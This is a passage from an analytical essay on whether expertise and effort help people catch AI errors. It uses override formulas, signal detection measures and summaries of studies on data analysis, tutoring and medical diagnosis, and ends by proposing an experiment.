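Catching more errors does not guarantee better answers, because people who check harder may also reject more right answers. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *h* the share of those that the user rejects, *c* the share of the rejected wrong answers that the user repairs, and *f* the false-alarm rate. If every false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the user changes the share of right answers by

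gain = e·h·c − (1 − e)·f.

Take a user who rejects 60% of wrong answers, repairs 80% of those and raises false alarms on only 5% of right answers. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the user repairs 48 and spoils 45, a gain of 0.003. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the same user repairs about 10 and spoils 49, a loss of 0.039. The user's skill has not changed, but there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Setting the gain to zero gives the error rate at which overriding breaks even,

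e = f / (h·c + f),

which is 9.4% for this user. For a novice with the same false-alarm rate who rejects 20% of wrong answers and repairs half of those, it is 33%.

The case for moderation is stronger under the formula than under the catch model. Suppose extra checking triples L as before and also raises everyone's false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%, with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, an expert who repairs 80% of the errors they catch would repair 29 more and spoil 27 more, a net gain of two that is barely worth the extra effort. A novice who repairs half would repair three more and spoil 27 more, a net loss of 24.

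These figures depend on the assumption that false alarms do lasting damage, but someone who doubts a right answer and confirms it by looking it up has lost only time. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, whereas the man with the beans would accept many unnecessary checks of the canning guide to avoid one case of botulism.

In Dong and colleagues' teaching-video study, *h* was 44% and *f* was 10%. If the raters had overridden the AI whenever they disagreed with it, and had always replaced its false scores with the right ones, overriding would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. In practice, the raters scored each video before seeing the AI's score, then revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was false and 17% where it was correct. They may still have acted on their doubts, since a rater could reject a false score by keeping their own.

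*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker should spend checking an AI's output, and finds that the best checking time rises with the error rate the worker believes the AI to have. Below some error rate, checking is not worthwhile, so a worker who wrongly believes the AI is below that threshold will not check at all. The threshold should be lower for experts if they find more errors per minute of checking, although their time also costs more.

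### Twenty professionals and a circular model

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, came closer than most researchers to observing expertise and effort together on the same AI error. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a data-analysis task with the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The company had used the task to assess applicants for data-science jobs, who had several days and no AI. The participants in the study had 30 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

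The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave the company. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they needed a stand-in for leaving. In trial runs, Ma and colleagues found that the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions, an error data scientists call label leakage. For instance, it might label everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict leaving from how many meetings people attend. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate without revealing anything about who leaves.

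Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who submitted them noticed it. Ma and colleagues had divided the participants into experts and novices by their answers to 28 questions about their experience and confidence in data science.

| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model | 6 | 9 |
| Submitted a circular model without noticing | 4 | 7 |
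| Average validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding of their own analysis | 51% | 22% |

Expertise made little difference to whether people submitted a circular model. Four of the six experts did, and four or five would have at the novices' rate. Experts had a clearer advantage in average understanding scores, which exclude people who produced too little to score, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One low scorer had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

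Two designers, both classed as novices, tried hard to check the agent's work by reading it. One went through it line by line and read most of the agent's responses aloud. The other said she "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading. Both scored 38% for validity, below the novices' average. Two other novices had AI do the checking. One set agents to criticise each other's work, and the other asked the agent whether it had included everything the task required. Both got complete analyses, but neither learned that the model was circular.

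Only two participants noticed the circularity or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists. They were among the four people, all experts, who explored the data before building anything and questioned the agent's choices when reviewing its work. Close checking exposed the flaw to some experts but to no novices, as the catch model predicts.

However, the pattern rests on two people. If two of the 20 had spotted the flaw by luck, there would still have been about a 5% chance that both were data scientists. The study also doesn't measure effort separately from expertise, because its categories describe how well people checked as much as how hard they tried. Ma and colleagues classed the designer who read line by line as a "surface" reviewer, while they credited the four experts with "critical guidance", which a person can hardly give without knowing the subject.

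Working carefully also left people less time to finish. One of the two data scientists who dealt with the circularity understood the analysis perfectly but completed only an eighth of the task. Across the study, people who understood their analysis better completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. With several days instead of half an hour, more experts might have found the flaw, or the novices might have learned enough to see it.

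Participants then reviewed another analysis without AI, and the experts had no advantage on one of the planted errors. The analysis reported a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, but its commentary explained what a negative correlation would mean. Nobody caught this, although it takes little more than comparing a number with a sentence. The data scientists presumably knew what a correlation near zero means, so they probably missed the error because they didn't look carefully enough.

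Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses to test. Their participants came from one company and rated their own expertise, and the study didn't assign anyone to check more or less carefully. It is good evidence that reading an analysis closely may not be enough for a novice, but it can't show how much more an expert gains from the same effort.

### Better judgement or more rejection

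Experts could also seem better at catching errors just because they reject more advice. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed to describe how well radar operators tell real signals from noise, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a person rejects and *F* the share of right answers that they reject. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who rejects answers at random has the same H and F, so their d′ is zero however many they reject. If someone becomes more suspicious of everything, both H and F rise and d′ can stay the same. Only a better ability to tell wrong answers from right ones raises d′.

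In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the data for such a comparison. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of natural ability. Everyone first took a short training module. The AI's advice was wrong for four judgements in each set of 20. The table shows the results when participants saw the advice without an explanation. The d′ values are calculated from the two rejection rates.

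| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Right advice rejected | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| d′ | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Right with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice and were no better at telling one from the other. Their higher rejection rate for wrong advice therefore doesn't show that expertise helped them catch errors. With only two possible verdicts, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, so the override formula puts the tutors' gain at 0.2 × 0.34 − 0.8 × 0.206, or about −0.10. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and the tutors about 70%.

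These tutors may not have been experts at this task, since without AI they judged praise no better than laypeople. Their training seems to have made them more confident in their judgement but not more accurate. The result therefore shows that a professional background can increase rejection without improving discrimination, but not that real skill has no effect on discrimination.

Confidence also seems to have mattered more than skill in Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment, where self-rated experts often refused the AI's advice even though it was always sound. In one version, the AI gave no advice on two of the early decisions. Self-rated experts in that version accepted 53% of the advice on the last two decisions, compared with 38% for those who had received advice every time. Everyone else accepted slightly less. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding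 when the AI sometimes gave no advice.

When the AI gave advice every time, self-rated experts who had started with a wrong answer accepted that advice 57% of the time early on but only 41% later, although the decline was not quite statistically significant. The advice hadn't got any worse, so they may have grown tired of weighing it against their own opinion. Participants' sense of their own expertise predicted how they responded when the AI gave no advice, but their accuracy did not. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the self-rated experts would have caught errors. It does show that a person can put effort into considering advice with no result except more false alarms.

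Medical experts also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with, and less likely to switch from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's correct one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, so their accuracy could have fallen less because they were generally reluctant to follow it. The same explanation could apply to Xu and colleagues' study, in which medical students followed the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

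The best evidence that expertise can improve discrimination comes from a study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). In Sweden, 259 doctors and medical students made diagnoses from 21 photographs of eardrums, first without advice and then with suggestions from a made-up AI. The suggestion was wrong for three photographs. The table compares the students' share of correct diagnoses with that of the most experienced doctors.

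| | AI right: before advice | AI right: after advice | AI wrong: before advice | AI wrong: after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Doctors with 11 or more years' experience | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

The experienced doctors did better with both right and wrong advice, so they were not just rejecting more of it. But wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points and the students' by 18, so they stayed ahead mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. In relative terms they were more resistant, since they kept almost two-thirds of their accuracy and the students kept about half. The choice of scale again determines whether expertise seems to protect people from bad advice or only to give them more right answers to begin with. The study had only three wrong suggestions and 34 doctors in the most experienced group, which is too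 few to settle the matter. Each photograph was on the screen for 30 seconds, so the experienced doctors' advantage does not come from looking for longer.

Across many tasks, people are poor at telling good advice from bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including some from dermatologists and endoscopists. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43, close to that of Chen and colleagues' participants, although the two figures cover different sets of cases.

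Berger and colleagues think experts' effort is better spent on judging the case than on judging the AI's advice. In the procedure they propose, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about four and a half percentage points overall. When the first person was among the least accurate third and the tiebreaker among the most accurate third, the procedure was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice. But it did not catch more of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The benefit came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, which were far more common than its wrong ones.

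### Asking people to check more

If expertise makes checking more effective, an instruction to check carefully should help experts more than novices. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction on 131 non-experts, who either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session and had advice from a pretend AI in the second. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and the end, but in the middle its accuracy fell in stages to 45%.

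Peters and Scharlau told some participants to use the AI's advice cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They told the others that the AI generally performed well and that they should use its advice. Here d′ measures how well people sorted the images, not how well they rejected bad advice. It rose from the first session to the second by 0.85 for the cautious group and by 0.89 for the others. Compared with the others, the cautious group gained less from correct advice and was harmed almost as much by wrong advice.

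The instruction worsened performance, as the first view predicts for novices, but the effect was tiny and varied across the four versions of the experiment. In one, a laboratory version with shapes, the instruction seemed to help. Both groups accepted about 77% of the advice, so the cautious group may not have checked much more than the other group. The instruction also encouraged them to use their intuition, which might help an expert but hurt someone who had learned the categories that week. The experiment included no experts, so there is no way to tell.

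General warnings have had little effect elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed AI advisors that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, and found that warnings about possible errors had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. One trial found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. By contrast, people caught more errors in three kinds of task when researchers told them where the AI tended to fail.

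Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification, which is close to the distinction between L and L × R. Studies that recorded both for experts and novices would show whether the same attempts succeed more often for experts. The reviewers found little research on stable differences between users, but cite one survey of workers. In it, workers confident in their own ability at a task reported more critical thinking, while those confident in the AI reported less. Experts may therefore check more without being asked, which makes it hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether their checking works better or they just do more of it.

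### More time

Time is the easiest measure of effort. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists averaged 89 seconds on mammograms where they consulted a wrong AI suggestion but still gave the right assessment, compared with 79 seconds across all cases. The extra time may have helped them overrule the AI, or disagreeing with it may have slowed them down. These correct overrides were relatively most common among the radiologists who examined the fewest mammograms per week and those who examined the most, which doesn't fit the simple idea that practice makes checking more effective.

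Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to varying time for both groups. Adding a written explanation to the AI's advice raised the average time per judgement from about 6 to 10 seconds for tutors and from 7 to 12 seconds for laypeople. Neither group became significantly more accurate. Their d′ values fell slightly, to about 0.34 and 0.37, because people rejected less of both the wrong and the right advice. But participants spent the extra time reading the AI's argument for its answer, which is different from looking for flaws in it.

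*The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes* (2017), a study without AI, compared pathologists and novices as they looked at images for blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The pathologists were clearly better, but instructions to hurry made both groups less cautious in similar ways. A hint that the next image probably showed a blast cell also biased both groups before they saw it.

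The researchers used a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. In its simplest form, the odds of a right answer are

P(right) / P(wrong) = exp(2av),

where *v* is the quality of the evidence a person extracts per second and *a* is how much evidence they require. Expertise raises v and caution raises a, so the two multiply. Doubling a person's caution squares their odds. A novice who was right 60% of the time would improve to 69%, and an expert who was right 80% of the time would improve to 94%, so extra care would help the expert more. But an expert who was already right 95% of the time could gain at most five points. Even if effort and expertise do multiply in people's heads, the advantage in percentage points can disappear when the task is easy for experts.

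### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests whether expertise changes the effect of checking effort on correct overrides. Ma and colleagues did not assign anyone to check more, Peters and Scharlau had no experts, and the pathologists had no AI to correct. Only two programmers in Mousavi and colleagues' study asked Copilot about security, though both were familiar with the subject. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study that followed AI users over three waves, lists expertise among the moderators of verification that still need systematic investigation.

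A direct test need not be very large if the catch model is roughly right. Researchers could measure people's knowledge of a subject, then randomly give experts and novices either a short or long time to check AI answers, some with planted errors. Suppose the four groups caught 3%, 9%, 18% and 54% of the errors, as in the first example. With one planted error per person, about 45 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point difference between the experts' gain and the novices'. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 400 people in each group.

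The researchers would also need to include many correct answers, so they could count the false alarms that the extra time produced, and to decide how participants could use that time. The experiment would favour experts if participants could only reread the answers, but novices might gain as much as experts, or more, if they could also open a good reference source.
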